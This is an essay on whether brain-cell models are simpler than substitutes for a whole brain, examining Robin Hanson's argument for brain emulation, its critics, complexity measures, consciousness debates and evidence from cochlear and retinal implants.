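# Whether brain cells can be modelled more simply than whole brains

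## The argument and its two opponents

Brain emulation is a proposed way of building an intelligent machine. Engineers would scan a particular human brain, record its cells and their connections, and run a model of all those cells on a computer. If the cell models are good enough and the connections are right, the computer should do roughly what the original brain would have done, even if nobody understands how the brain produces thought. No one has come close to doing this for a human brain. How hard it would be depends a great deal on how complicated each cell model has to be.

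The more familiar alternative is to write or train software that does what people can do, without copying anyone's brain. Comparing the two projects requires asking whether a working substitute for a brain cell is simpler than one for a whole brain.

In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, the economist Robin Hanson expects researchers to find substitutes for brain cells before they find substitutes for whole brains. Hanson teaches at George Mason University and wrote *The Age of Em*, a book about a future society of emulated people. He published the post on his blog during a burst of excitement about AI, when few neuroscientists publicly predicted emulation soon and nobody had surveyed them about it. Many people, he thought, took this difference in excitement as a sign that substitutes for brains would come first. Hanson gave it little weight because such bursts had come every decade or two,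 and the median published forecast had long put human-level AI thirty years away. Excitement is also weak evidence here because it depends on money and attention at least as much as on the difficulty of the problem.

### Two routes to human-level AI

Hanson uses "ordinary AI" to mean every way of making smart software other than brain emulation. He points out that both routes require somebody to understand something well enough to build a functional replacement for it. Researchers in ordinary AI have to do this for the whole brain, with algorithms that can substitute for nearly everything useful it does. Emulation only requires replacing what cells do for the brain, which is to take in signals, change their internal states and send out signals. A cell model is a rule that does these three things, and it can leave out how real cells reproduce and defend themselves.

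In an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, Hanson compared emulation to moving old software onto a new computer (Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*). One approach is to watch the old program, guess how it works and write a similar one. Another is to write an emulator, a program that makes the new machine behave like the old one, so that the old software runs unchanged. To write the emulator, a programmer needs to understand the old machine but not the old software.

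The technology writer Timothy Lee (2011), in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, thought Hanson was being inconsistent. Hanson had first talked as if one could copy a brain without understanding it, then said that one must identify the brain's key signals and how it transforms them, which seemed to Lee to require a lot of understanding. Hanson replied in *Signal Mappers Decouple* that engineers need a decent model of how each type of cell handles signals, but don't need to understand anything above that level. The scan supplies everything else, such as which cell connects to which, as data that nobody has to interpret. A whole-brain emulation would be enormous if one counts the scanned data, but Hanson claims simplicity only for the part that people have to work out themselves.

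### What the cells are

Neurons carry most of the brain's fast signals. A typical neuron receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends signals along a single fibre called the axon. When input pushes the neuron's voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels down the axon. The axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. At most synapses, the spike releases chemicals called neurotransmitters, which cross a tiny gap and raise or lower the next neuron's voltage.

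Synapses grow stronger or weaker depending on their activity. Neuroscientists call this plasticity and regard it as a main physical basis of learning and memory. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, are chemicals that often spread beyond a single synapse and change how groups of neurons respond to their inputs. The brain also contains glia, a large class of cells that insulate and supply neurons, clear away used chemicals, and in some cases influence synapses.

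A human brain has about 86 billion neurons by the usual estimate, though older texts give 100 billion. The Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, puts the number of synapses at nearly a quadrillion (10¹⁵), or more than ten thousand per neuron, but other common estimates are several times lower. The institute also says that neurons probably come in hundreds of types, that many glia remain poorly understood, and that a single synapse, with its molecular switches, is more like a thousand transistors than one.

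These facts show that Hanson's phrase about changing internal states covers more than it seems to. If cell models turned input spikes into output spikes correctly for one second but ignored plasticity, a brain built from them could not learn. The internal state has to include whatever the cell alters as it learns, and the model needs the rules for altering it. If glia take part in the signalling, they need models too. All this adds to the modelling work required, but it doesn't refute Hanson, who speaks of brain cells in general and asks for a model of every type.

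Emulation also needs scans of sufficient spatial and chemical resolution, and enough cheap, fast, parallel computers. Hanson told Horgan that none of the three technologies was good enough yet, but that all of them probably would be within roughly a century. In the post he argues that more complex cells make both the scanning and the computing harder. Suppose the cell model needs one stored number per synapse, and each number takes one byte. With a quadrillion synapses, the scan must deliver a petabyte of data, which the computer must keep updating. If the chemical state of each synapse matters, and takes a hundred numbers to describe, the data grow a hundredfold and the scanner has to detect molecules as well as shapes. The computer's work grows too, at least if all those numbers change as the brain runs.

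The dependence is only partial. Even if every neuron were as simple as a light switch, someone would still have to trace each fibre through the tissue, which sets a minimum resolution for the scan. This is consistent with Hanson's claim that the comparison of the two routes "mainly" comes down to the complexity of the models.

### The argument step by step

Hanson does not number his steps. Laid out one at a time, they run roughly as follows:

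1. What a brain cell does for the brain is narrow: it takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends out signals.
2. Roles of this kind usually have simple models, however complicated the cell that performs them.
3. Human ability spans a very wide range of tasks.
4. A system that covers so many tasks has to be complex, even if a simple system could do any one of them.
5. So the best models of brain cells are probably simpler than the best substitutes for a whole brain.

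Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, because emulation only requires modelling the part of a cell's activity that matters to the brain. Premise 2 needs evidence. Hanson says that engineers have already emulated parts of the brain that process the first inputs of sight and sound, and that what the cells there do for the brain looks pretty simple. The same goes for most organs of the body, where most cells do something simple for the whole. He also argues on theoretical grounds that a system for handling signals works only if it shields them from most of the other activity inside it. The examples from sight and hearing support the premise, but they are not a random sample, because the parts that engineers have managed to copy are likely to be among the easier ones. Lee adds that engineers had to know how to build a microphone from scratch before they could build a replacement for an ear.

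On the premises about breadth, Hanson thinks people mostly use the word "intelligence" to mean "mental betterness", and he sees no reason why that should be much simpler than being better at things in general. Large chunks of the brain by volume may have simple models while the remaining chunks hold a great deal of complexity. In a conversation written up by Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, he compared intelligence to an economy made up of industries, where a breakthrough in software gives Google an edge in its own industry but does not let it outcompete every other firm in the world.

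Hanson also observes in the post that successful AI systems had so far done only a small range of human tasks. General-purpose language models have since made that observation out of date. Premise 4 could still be true, since a system that does many things may be very complex inside, but he can no longer use the observation to support it.

### Who denies what

A brain consists of brain cells, so it cannot be simpler than they are. Hanson grants that the simplest adequate substitute for a brain could still be simpler than the simplest adequate substitute for a cell. On Hanson's account, this would happen if the brain's substitute were far simpler than the brain, while the cell's substitute were almost as complex as the cell. In that case, humans would soon find a design for intelligence far simpler than the evolved one, and the evolved design would depend on messy cellular detail that no clever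 modelling could remove.

He finds that combination hard to believe, partly because natural selection has had a long time to favour brains that are simpler and need fewer resources. One reader of Hanson's post replied by asking whether a leg or a wheel is simpler, and noted that people built combustion engines long before they built viable robotic legs. The reply has some force, because selection works by modifying existing bodies, so its failure to reach a simpler design is only modest evidence that none exists.

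Some critics deny premise 2. Lee argues that programmers can emulate a computer only because its designers specified which details matter. Neurons have no such specification, so any model of one relies on guesses about what to leave out, and small errors would compound as they do in a weather forecast. He sees no reason to expect a neuron to be reduced to a tractable mathematical model. The physicist Richard Jones argues that the basic unit of information processing in biology is the molecule, so a map of neurons and their connections falls well short of capturing the state of a brain. Hanson, in *Reply to Jones on Ems*, answers that the same reasoning would apply to bones, muscles and lungs, yet engineers have built replacements for these without modelling them molecule by molecule.

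Lee's second objection disputes none of the numbered premises. He says that even with a perfect scan and a full account of each neuron, simulating the whole brain might take more computing power than anyone will ever have. His example was protein folding. Computer scientists class the general problem as NP-hard, which means, roughly, that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the cases grow. A commenter soon pointed out that this concerns the hardest cases and need not hold for typical ones. Since then Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, trained on known protein structures, has predicted the shapes of many proteins with useful accuracy, which Lee had thought unlikely within our lifetimes. This weakens his example, but AlphaFold does not simulate the folding, so its success does not settle how much computing power a brain would need. If Lee is right about the computing power,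 emulation would fail even if each cell had a simple model.

The other camp denies premise 4, holding that intelligence is essentially simple and that much of what a human brain contains is irrelevant to it. Hanson attributes this view to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who once shared his blog. The two of them and their colleagues argued at length in a series of posts about how suddenly AI might take off, so Hanson's account of his opponent's view deserves some caution. Rafal Smigrodzki (2016) states the view directly in *sciam blog article*, a message to a mailing list. He agrees that some parts of the brain are very complicated, but says that those parts have little to do with being smart.

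The two denials are independent. Someone could think that neurons need molecular detail and also that human ability is a vast patchwork, in which case both routes are hard and it is unclear which is harder. Someone else could reject premise 4 because they think intelligence rests on a few principles, but might still accept Hanson's conclusion if they think a neuron is simpler still. To reverse the conclusion, a critic has to show that *b* is smaller than *c*, and neither denial shows this without some estimate of their sizes.

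Another reader of the post, who had worked in a lab that simulated neural networks, reported that the lab found a network simpler to model than a detailed neuron. But the lab was comparing a network of very simple cell models, which used a basic learning rule in place of the varied chemistry of real cells, with an attempt to reproduce a cell in full. This is the wrong comparison for Hanson's claim, which concerns cell models that are good enough to do the cell's job in a brain. Such models may be much closer to the simple kind.

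### A bet about likelihood

Hanson calls his conclusion "my bet", and says the chances "look pretty good" that what most brain cells do for the brain is simple. He reasons from cases that people understand to cases that they don't, so a single example, such as a type of neuron that is hard to model simply or a successful artificial ear, neither refutes nor proves his argument. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reports that examples of single large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. It also reports that he would give particular weight to important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates. Either kind of evidence would count against premise 4.

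Hanson has a separate bet with Joshua Fox on which route wins. They will judge it at the first moment when machine intelligence of human level or better controls more computing power than ordinary biological humans do. If emulations, or systems derived from them, control most of that power, Fox owes Hanson whatever $3,000 invested in a stock-market index fund at the time of the bet is then worth; otherwise Fox wins.

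Hanson could lose that wager even if he is right about cells. One reason, according to Smigrodzki, is that a programmer can change some code and see the first results in five minutes, while a neuroscientist who alters a mouse waits between six months and a couple of years. Trial and error therefore goes about ten thousand times faster in ordinary AI research, so AI researchers might well finish first even though their problem is harder.

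## What "simpler" and "good enough" mean

Hanson's bet compares models of brain cells with a substitute for a whole brain, and nobody has finished either. Saying which is simpler requires a measure that applies to both. Computer scientists use description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a million zeros has a very small description length, because one line of code prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a description length close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it.

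Changing the programming language makes a limited difference, since it changes a description length by at most the length of a translator between the two languages. A bigger problem is that no general procedure can compute description lengths. A programmer who writes a working program of a thousand bits has proved that a thousand is enough, but usually can't prove that no shorter program would work. Similarly, if a neuroscientist finds that a good model of some neuron takes ten thousand parameters, somebody may later find a smaller one, and the same is true of AI systems. Failure to find a simple model of a neuron, or a simple design for a mind, is only weak evidence that none exists, at least until many people have looked hard.

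### Other things people mean by "simple"

Some people judge how simple a model is by counting its parameters, the numbers someone has to set before running it. This count can overstate or understate the model's complexity. A network with a billion weights has a short description if a ten-line program generates them all, and a model with five parameters may need pages of equations.

Others mean that the model takes less computing, measured by how many arithmetic operations it needs for each second it simulates. A model with a short description can still take a lot of computing. A chess program that searches every possible continuation can be written in a few lines, but it would run for longer than the age of the universe. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, a philosophy paper about brain-like computer hardware, describes a model of a forest fire on a grid of squares, each of which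 is empty, holds a tree or holds a burning tree. At every step, a tree next to a burning tree catches fire, other trees stay as they are, a burning tree leaves an empty square, and an empty square stays empty. Those four rules are the same length whether the grid has a hundred squares or a hundred billion, but the amount of computing grows with the number of squares. A brain emulation would similarly apply a fairly small set of rules to an enormous number of cells.

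Finally, "simple" may mean easy to discover, which is different from being short. Einstein needed about eight years to find the field equations of general relativity, though they fit on one line. Compiling a telephone directory takes no insight, even though the result is very long.

Hanson infers which route is easier by estimating which model is less complex. This is reasonable when researchers search for both models in similar ways, since there are far fewer short programs than long ones to search through. It is less safe when researchers can automate the search for only one of the models. If a computer can fit a long model to data without human insight, researchers may find that model before a short one that requires insight.

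### A cell, a brain and their substitutes

The complexity of a thing is different from the complexity of the best model that can do its job. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the standard technical review of emulation, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), after a 2007 workshop that Hanson attended. They put the number of molecules in a human brain at about 10²⁵ and allowed 31 bytes to record the type, position, velocity and state of each. That comes to 3.6 petabytes for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons, if each neuron's share includes the glia and fluid around it. A cell model with a thousand 16-bit parameters takes two kilobytes, nearly two trillion times less. Whether two kilobytes is enough depends on what the model has to reproduce accurately.

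The fidelity standard specifies how closely, and in which respects, a model must match the original to count as a replacement. For a given standard, the relevant measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest program that meets it. Making the standard stricter can lengthen that program but can't shorten it, because any program that meets the stricter standard also meets the looser one.

Hanson's remark that a brain cannot be simpler than its cells is almost exactly right in terms of description length. Suppose a program prints a complete description of a brain, neuron by neuron. To get a description of one neuron, a programmer can run it and keep only the entry with a certain number. Picking one entry out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, because 2³⁶ is roughly 69 billion. So, writing K for description length,

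K(neuron) ≤ K(brain) + about 36 bits + a small constant,

where the constant covers the few lines of code that do the picking. Strictly speaking, then, a brain could be simpler than one of its neurons, but only by a trivial amount. The gap can be large for other things. A short program can print every possible book of a given length in alphabetical order, though most of those books have no short description of their own. There the number that picks out one book is about as long as the book. A brain has far too few cells for this to happen.

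A whole can't be simpler than its parts, but a substitute for a brain need not contain substitutes for cells, so it could be simpler than they are. Offices once employed rooms full of clerks to do sums. A room of clerks can't be simpler than one clerk, yet a pocket calculator, which is far simpler than any clerk, can replace the whole room. People who think that intelligence rests on a few principles expect AI to replace the brain in roughly this way. But the example also supports Hanson's view. Each clerk's job was to take some numbers, add them and pass on the result, and a model of that job is no more complicated than the calculator. A clerk seems hopelessly complex to model only if the model has to cover the whole person, which the office didn't need.

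### Counting what a brain has learned

Let *c* be the length of the shortest adequate set of cell models, with one model per cell type, and *b* the length of the shortest adequate substitute for a brain. Hanson bets that *c* is smaller than *b*. Whether this bet is interesting depends on what *b* includes.

Suppose, for illustration, that the brain has 3,000 types of cell, more than the hundreds of neuron types that the Allen Institute thinks likely, and that the model of each type has 1,000 parameters of 16 bits. All the cell models together then take 6 megabytes of storage. Suppose also that the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses and that the strength of each takes 5 bits. The strengths alone then take about 62 terabytes, or ten million times as much. Each cell model would need ten billion parameters for the cell models to take as much storage as the synapse strengths.

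The figure of 5 bits per synapse is open to dispute. Sandberg and Bostrom report estimates of 3 to 5 bits from the geometry of brain tissue, a little under 1 bit from models of associative memory, and a quarter of a bit from a model of Purkinje cells, the large neurons of the cerebellum. Even the lowest estimate gives 3 terabytes for 10¹⁴ synapses. Storing the wiring would add much more. John Fiala, a participant in the workshop, allowed 36 bits to identify each of the two neurons that a synapse joins, which comes to 900 terabytes for the same number of synapses, though a more efficient code would need less.

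If all of this counts towards *b*, Hanson is right almost by definition. The margin is smaller if we count only what people can show they have learned. Sandberg and Bostrom cite the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who estimated from memory experiments that people learn about two bits per waking second. His total was 1.5 billion bits, or around 190 megabytes. This is only thirty times the illustrative 6 megabytes, and cell models with 31,000 parameters each would match it. A brain may use terabytes of synaptic storage to hold far less usable knowledge, and a substitute worker would need only the knowledge.

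Either way, a victory of this kind would be uninteresting. Nobody who thinks intelligence is simple believes that a person's memories can be described briefly. Nobody has to work out the memories either, since a scan would copy them for an emulation, and an AI system would get its own from training. The contested comparison is between the cell models and the *design* of a mind, which includes its overall architecture, its learning methods, and any abilities or goals it starts with, but not what it learns. From here on, *b* means the length of that design.

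The line between design and learning is blurry. Some of a brain's wiring grows before the brain has any experience, so not all of the 62 terabytes are learned. There is also a risk of underestimating *b*, because a short learning program may work only if it is trained on carefully prepared material, in which case some of the design is in the preparation.

### Three standards

Hanson requires ordinary AI to do nearly all of a brain's useful work, which is the standard of a substitute worker. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a similar standard, an emulation that can fill a social role, for example by doing all the tasks of some normally human job. The worker standard leaves room for error, since most people still do their jobs after a bad night's sleep or a mild painkiller. An emulation that differed from the original brain by about as much would be good enough, even if many of its neurons fired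 at slightly wrong times.

Richard Jones sets a much harder test in *Your mind will not be uploaded*. He requires a simulation "indistinguishable in its outputs from the brain itself", which should accurately predict what the individual will do and convince an outside observer that it has captured that individual's identity. The first of these demands is too strong if taken literally. Jones himself holds that the molecular processes in the brain are random at bottom, so two perfect copies of a brain, started in the same state, would soon do different things, and neither would predict the other. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences grow until the outcomes have little in common. They ask instead that an emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done, given the same noise. With that change,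 Jones's test becomes a reasonable standard for being the same person.

Sandberg and Bostrom also give a weaker criterion for emulating an individual. The emulation must resemble the original brain more than it resembles any other, and must keep most of the original's memories and skills. A friend might easily notice differences between such an emulation and the original person.

The remaining standard is that the emulation be conscious, with the same kind of experiences as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom list this standard but set it aside as poorly understood. They also separate it from personal identity, the question of whether the emulation would *be* the original person or only someone very like them.

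Of the three standards, only the worker standard applies naturally to both sides of Hanson's bet. Builders of ordinary AI are not trying to reproduce a particular person, and they can succeed commercially whether or not their systems feel anything. A critic who requires cell models to preserve a particular person, but requires AI only to do a job, raises *c* without changing *b*. The stricter standards matter a great deal to someone who hopes to survive as an emulation, but they affect the bet only if meeting the worker standard turns out to require meeting them too.

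### Whether consciousness needs finer detail

The best-known argument that it doesn't is in the philosopher David Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a patient's neurons one at a time with silicon chips, each of which responds to inputs exactly as the old neuron did, so the patient's behaviour never changes. If the finished silicon brain has no experience, then experience either disappears at a single replacement, which would make one neuron among billions decisive, or fades gradually. If it fades, at some stage the patient has only dim experiences but sincerely reports vivid ones, with nothing wrong with their reasoning. Chalmers finds this very implausible.

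Chalmers also imagines a switch that moves part of the brain's work between neurons and chips. If the chips gave rise to different experiences, flipping the switch back and forth might make red things look blue and then red again, yet the patient would notice nothing, because noticing is part of how the brain functions. He concludes that functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, fully determines conscious experience. If he is right, cell models that get the signalling right will also get the experience right, without modelling anything else.

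The philosopher Ned Block thinks this begs the question, since unchanged behaviour shows that experience is unchanged only to someone who already believes that the two go together. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Rosa Cao (2022) questions whether a chip could even do what a neuron does. Evolution never separated the brain's metabolism from its handling of information. ATP, the molecule that powers cells, also carries signals between neurons. Nitric oxide, a gas, diffuses through the tissue and affects neurons without a synapse. Astrocytes, a type of glia, help regulate synapses. A neuron also alters itself as it works. Cao argues that only a narrow range of materials can do a job with so many entangled parts.

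As she points out, her argument is compatible with Chalmers's principle that the same organisation brings the same experience, because her doubt is about whether very different materials can have the same organisation. Andreas Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, likewise observes that the principle would still hold if the laws of nature allowed only neurons, glia and the like to organise themselves in the required way, which would make Chalmers's chips impossible.

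Hanson's argument depends on how much Cao's examples add to *c*. Nitric oxide adds a concentration at each point in the tissue and a rule for how the gas spreads. The other processes also add variables and rules. These make the cell models longer, but nobody has shown that their total length comes anywhere near that of a design for a mind. Cao is much less pessimistic about narrow abilities tested under restricted conditions, because far fewer of the brain's properties matter there. Her doubts are about the full collection of mental states in ordinary life. A general-purpose worker falls between the two, so her view doesn't clearly rule one out.

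Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney who credits Cao's influence, thinks the idea of a perfect functional duplicate is confused (*Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, 2023). Any chip will differ from a neuron in some detail, such as a millisecond's delay. Functional similarity comes in degrees, and there is no privileged degree at which two systems do "the same thing". As the surgeons replace more neurons with chips, small differences in timing and behaviour build up, so nothing guarantees that experience stays the same.

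When Godfrey-Smith gave the talk, Chalmers replied that neurons are noisy, so their response to an input varies within a range, and a chip whose response falls within that range does as well as the neuron can reliably do. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons constantly change their own rules of operation, so the effects compound over time, and comparing single responses misses this.

The answer succeeds against a crude version of the reply. A chip that always responded at the late edge of the band would pass every individual test and still push the brain steadily off course. If the chip also matched how often each response occurs and how each response changes the cell, its errors would still compound, but only as a real neuron's noise does, and the resulting history would be one the original brain might have had. The disagreement is then about whether a cell model can get these probabilities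 right, which experiments can investigate.

### When a model is the wrong kind of thing

Godfrey-Smith also suggests that experience depends on slow electrical rhythms that spread across large parts of the brain and involve movements of ions too weak to trigger spikes. In an experiment he describes, researchers showed fruit flies a large and a small object, each flickering at its own rate. Flies normally prefer large objects, and activity in their brains followed the large one's flicker more closely. When the researchers switched on a reward circuit to make the small object attractive, rhythms of 20 to 30 cycles per second in the flies' brains followed its flicker instead. This is decent evidence that the rhythms play a part in attention, but much weaker evidence about feeling, and Godfrey-Smith calls his own step from attention to feeling a conjecture.

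A cell model that tracked voltages as well as spikes could reproduce such rhythms as numbers in a computer. Godfrey-Smith doesn't think this would be enough. In his view, an artificial system would need different hardware from present-day computers to be even a fly-like candidate for consciousness, whatever program it ran. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* distinguishes simulations from duplicates. A simulation shares a mathematical structure with its target, as the forest-fire program does with a real fire, while a duplicate has the same relevant physical properties and works by the same causal processes.

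Eric Mandelbaum (2022) faces a similar choice about brain emulation in *Everything and More*. He argues that a connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which, would not be enough to reproduce a mind. Neuromodulators change how neurons behave without appearing on the map, and a drug can make someone calm, excited or sleepy while probably leaving the map unchanged. One possibility, which Mandelbaum calls subneural functionalism, is that the functions that matter lie below the level of the neuron, perhaps as far down as its biochemistry. The other, which he calls the biological theory, is that consciousness depends on the specific machinery of the brain, such as its constant conversion of signals between electrical and chemical form.

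If subneural functionalism is true, the cell models need more variables, and *c* grows. If the biological theory is true, a longer model wouldn't help, because no program on an ordinary computer would be conscious. Comparing *b* and *c* doesn't address that problem.

Block's main evidence for the biological theory comes from a memory experiment. Subjects glimpse three rows of four letters. If a cue then picks out one row, they can report three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can report only three or four letters in total. Block infers that the subjects consciously saw all twelve letters but could not report most of them. This would refute theories that equate being conscious with being available for report and other uses. The inference is controversial, and even if it is sound, it does not establish the biological theory. Experience might depend on something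 the visual system does before a report is possible, and a suitable program might do that too. Mandelbaum himself says only that the biological theory is still very much alive.

He also argues that consciousness may matter for useful work, in which case meeting the worker standard could require meeting the hardest of the three. He says an emulation will do nothing without some motivation, and that wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. Without desires, it might not even have beliefs, and it would be a giant calculator that nobody knew how to control.

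This is a serious problem for a connectome that leaves out neuromodulators, but less so for the emulation Hanson has in mind. His cell models must reproduce whatever changes a cell's signals, so they would include dopamine's effects on the circuits that make people get up and start working. If the models are accurate enough, the emulation would send its simulated hands the same commands as the original brain would have sent. It would do the work even if it felt nothing, although the lack of feeling would matter enormously for other reasons.

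### From a standard to a level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom arrange possible emulations in eleven levels, from abstract modules of thought at level 1 to quantum physics at level 11. Each level from 4 to 10 adds detail to the one before. The table gives some of these levels with Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain, including its learned content.

| Level | What the model tracks | Storage (terabytes) | Operations per second |
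|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4. Spiking network | Each neuron's spikes and the state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also voltages, currents and ion channels within each cell | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 1 million | 10²⁵ |
| 7. Proteome | Also proteins and the activity of genes | 10 million | 10²⁶ |
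| 10. Single molecules | The position and motion of every molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

Storage and computing needs rise at different rates. Going from level 4 to level 5 increases the storage needed by a quarter but the computing by a factor of 10,000, because the computer has to update many small compartments of every cell at short intervals. The estimates are rough, and Sandberg and Bostrom call them quite debatable.

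More detailed models mostly require people to understand less. Scientists know the basic mechanics of molecules well, the physics of cell membranes less well, and the functions of whole brain areas hardly at all. The rules at level 10 could therefore be fairly short, and nearly all the difficulty would be in the scan and the computing. If Jones is right that only a molecular model is good enough, emulation is hopeless for the foreseeable future, but not for lack of a simple enough rule. Hanson could then still be right about models, even if his preferred route failed.

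An informal poll at the 2007 workshop about the level that emulation requires produced a rough consensus on levels 4 to 6. Two participants thought a coarser model might be enough, and two others suggested that some elements from levels 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first. Fiala thought that capturing an individual would take at least level 4, and that capturing everything ion channels and internal chemistry contribute would probably take level 6 or finer. Others put the minimum for an individual at level 5. The answers depended on what the emulation had to capture, and they were guesses from a small group with a special interest in emulation. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student at MIT who uses AI to map brain wiring, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that scientists still have no consensus on what "good enough" means.

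The levels also help explain the mistake in the comment from Hanson's reader, whose lab had found networks simpler to model than neurons. The lab modelled its network at about level 3 or 4 and its single neuron at level 5 or 6. If the network's simple cells were good enough for the lab's purposes, then the rule they followed was an adequate cell model. The network program contained that rule, so, as with a brain and its neurons, the rule can't be appreciably longer than the program. If the lab had needed realistic chemistry, it would have had to add the chemistry to the network's cells too, and the network would again have been more complicated than the single neuron.

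## Whether signalling can be separated from the rest of the cell

A brain cell contains trillions of molecules, and most of what they do keeps the cell alive. In January 2011, while answering Timothy Lee, Hanson gave a general reason to think that a cell model can leave nearly all of them out. He treats a brain cell as a signal processor, a physical system that engineers or evolution have shaped to keep a certain relation between its inputs and outputs. His reasoning has four steps:

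1. A signal processor has vastly more degrees of freedom than signals. A degree of freedom is a quantity that can vary separately from the others, such as the position of one atom.
2. If those extra quantities had much influence on the signals, the outputs would depend on them as well as on the inputs, and the processor would fail at its job.
3. So whatever shaped the processor must have shielded its signals from most of the rest. Hanson calls this shielding decoupling.
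4. A model of the processor therefore needs only the signals and the rules by which each part turns input signals into output signals.

Richard Jones illustrates the argument well with phone chips in *Your mind will not be uploaded*, though he rejects it for brains. No two chips are alike atom by atom, and nobody could simulate one at the level of quantum mechanics. Engineers can still predict a chip's outputs reliably because its circuits have sharp thresholds. Any voltage in a high range counts as a 1 and any in a low range as a 0, so many arrangements of atoms give the same result.

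Hanson allows one exception. Some ways of processing signals benefit from noise, so a system that uses them may be built to couple its signals to almost any random quantity. A model can replace that quantity with a random-number generator.

The second step is strongest for quantities that vary unpredictably, and weaker for those that stay constant or change predictably with the signals. Calcium inside a dendrite, for example, rises after a burst of activity and stays high for a while, so a cell could use it as a record of recent events. Hanson would count calcium as one of the cell's internal signals and include it in the model. This keeps the argument valid, but it also means the argument can't establish how many internal signals a neuron has. Hanson admits that nobody knows the number for a human brain, and that emulation gets harder as that number grows.

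### Artificial ears and eyes

Hanson's main evidence was artificial ears, which 200,000 people had at the time. A cochlear implant picks up sound with a microphone and stimulates the auditory nerve through a row of electrodes, usually about twenty, which replace several thousand sound-sensitive cells. Its designers did not have to model the chemistry of those cells. Hanson expects someone with one real and one artificial ear could tell the difference, but the implant is good enough for most practical purposes.

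A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, credited this success more to the brain's plasticity than to the implant's accuracy. This seems largely right, since people usually need months of practice to make sense of what they hear through an implant, while the brain learns an unfamiliar code. The implant is therefore better evidence that brains tolerate crude inputs than that a simple model reproduces what ear cells send. An emulation would have no living brain to adapt, so the learning rules in its cell models would have to provide the adaptation.

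Hanson also predicted that artificial eyes would soon prove the same point. The first to reach the market, the Argus II, received European approval later in 2011. It had sixty electrodes and let most users see little more than patches of light and rough shapes. Its maker stopped producing it within a decade.

A much better device, called PRIMA, went on sale in Europe in 2026. Surgeons place a chip two millimetres square under the damaged centre of the retina, according to New Atlas' *Wireless retinal implant approved for sale across 30 countries*. A camera on a pair of glasses records the scene, and a projector sends it to the chip as near-infrared light. Each of the chip's 378 pixels turns the light into an electrical pulse that stimulates nearby retinal cells.

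In *Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (2025), Frank Holz and colleagues tested PRIMA on people with geographic atrophy, an advanced form of macular degeneration that destroys the light-sensitive cells at the centre of the retina. Of the 38 patients who received the implant, 32 completed the assessment after a year, and 26 of those could read at least ten more letters on a standard eye chart than before. The trial had no control group and compared patients only with their own earlier vision. The glasses can also magnify letters, which probably accounts for some of the improvement.

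The manufacturer, Science Corp. (2026), reported in October that the average gain had risen from 24.5 letters after one year to 29 after three. But it had three-year vision results for only 18 of the 38 patients, and people whose implants work well may be more willing to come back for tests.

Artificial eyes did arrive, but one that lets blind people read took about fifteen years, which is longer than "soon" suggests. PRIMA also replaces only the photoreceptors. The retina has several layers of neurons that process the image before it reaches the brain, and PRIMA depends on the ones that survive. It is evidence that photoreceptors do a simple enough job for a solar cell to take over part of it, but it doesn't show that the neurons behind them do a simple job too.

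This fits Lee's complaint that an artificial ear is a poor example because engineers already knew how to do an ear's job. Photoreceptors are a poor example for a similar reason. Their job can be stated in a sentence, but nobody can yet do that for a typical neuron in the cortex.

Hanson's approach to emulation needs only models of how cells handle signals, and he says that neuroscientists already have pretty good ones for some types of cell. That seems right up to a point, since a technician could record a neuron's responses and fit a model to them without knowing what the neuron contributes to thought. Implants show that a device can do a cell's job without the cell's chemistry once somebody knows what that job is, but they don't test whether fitting a model to recorded responses would work, because their designers never used that method.

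### Knocks and drugs

Hanson's other evidence is about the whole brain. People can suffer a blow to the head and still think roughly as well as before. They can also take moderate doses of drugs that interfere directly with neurotransmitters and still do most of what most jobs require.

Drugs are a better example than a blow to the head. A blow jolts the whole brain but lasts only a moment, so it provides little evidence about whether cells depend on finer details. A drug changes the behaviour of millions of synapses for hours, which is roughly what would happen if a cell model were slightly wrong everywhere. Since people cope with this, a brain built from slightly inaccurate cell models might cope too, at least well enough to serve as a substitute worker.

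The tolerance has limits. A tenth of a milligram of LSD transforms a person's experience for most of a day, and an anaesthetic stops it altogether. These drugs act on receptors that carry signals, so Hanson's argument doesn't imply that brains should tolerate them. But they do show that a modeller can't tell whether a molecule matters from how little of it is present.

### Missing specifications and growing errors

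In *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, Lee bases his objection about missing specifications on the distinction between emulation and simulation. An emulator of an old games console can behave exactly like the console, however long it runs. Lee thinks people can only simulate a brain, and that a simulation is only ever approximately right.

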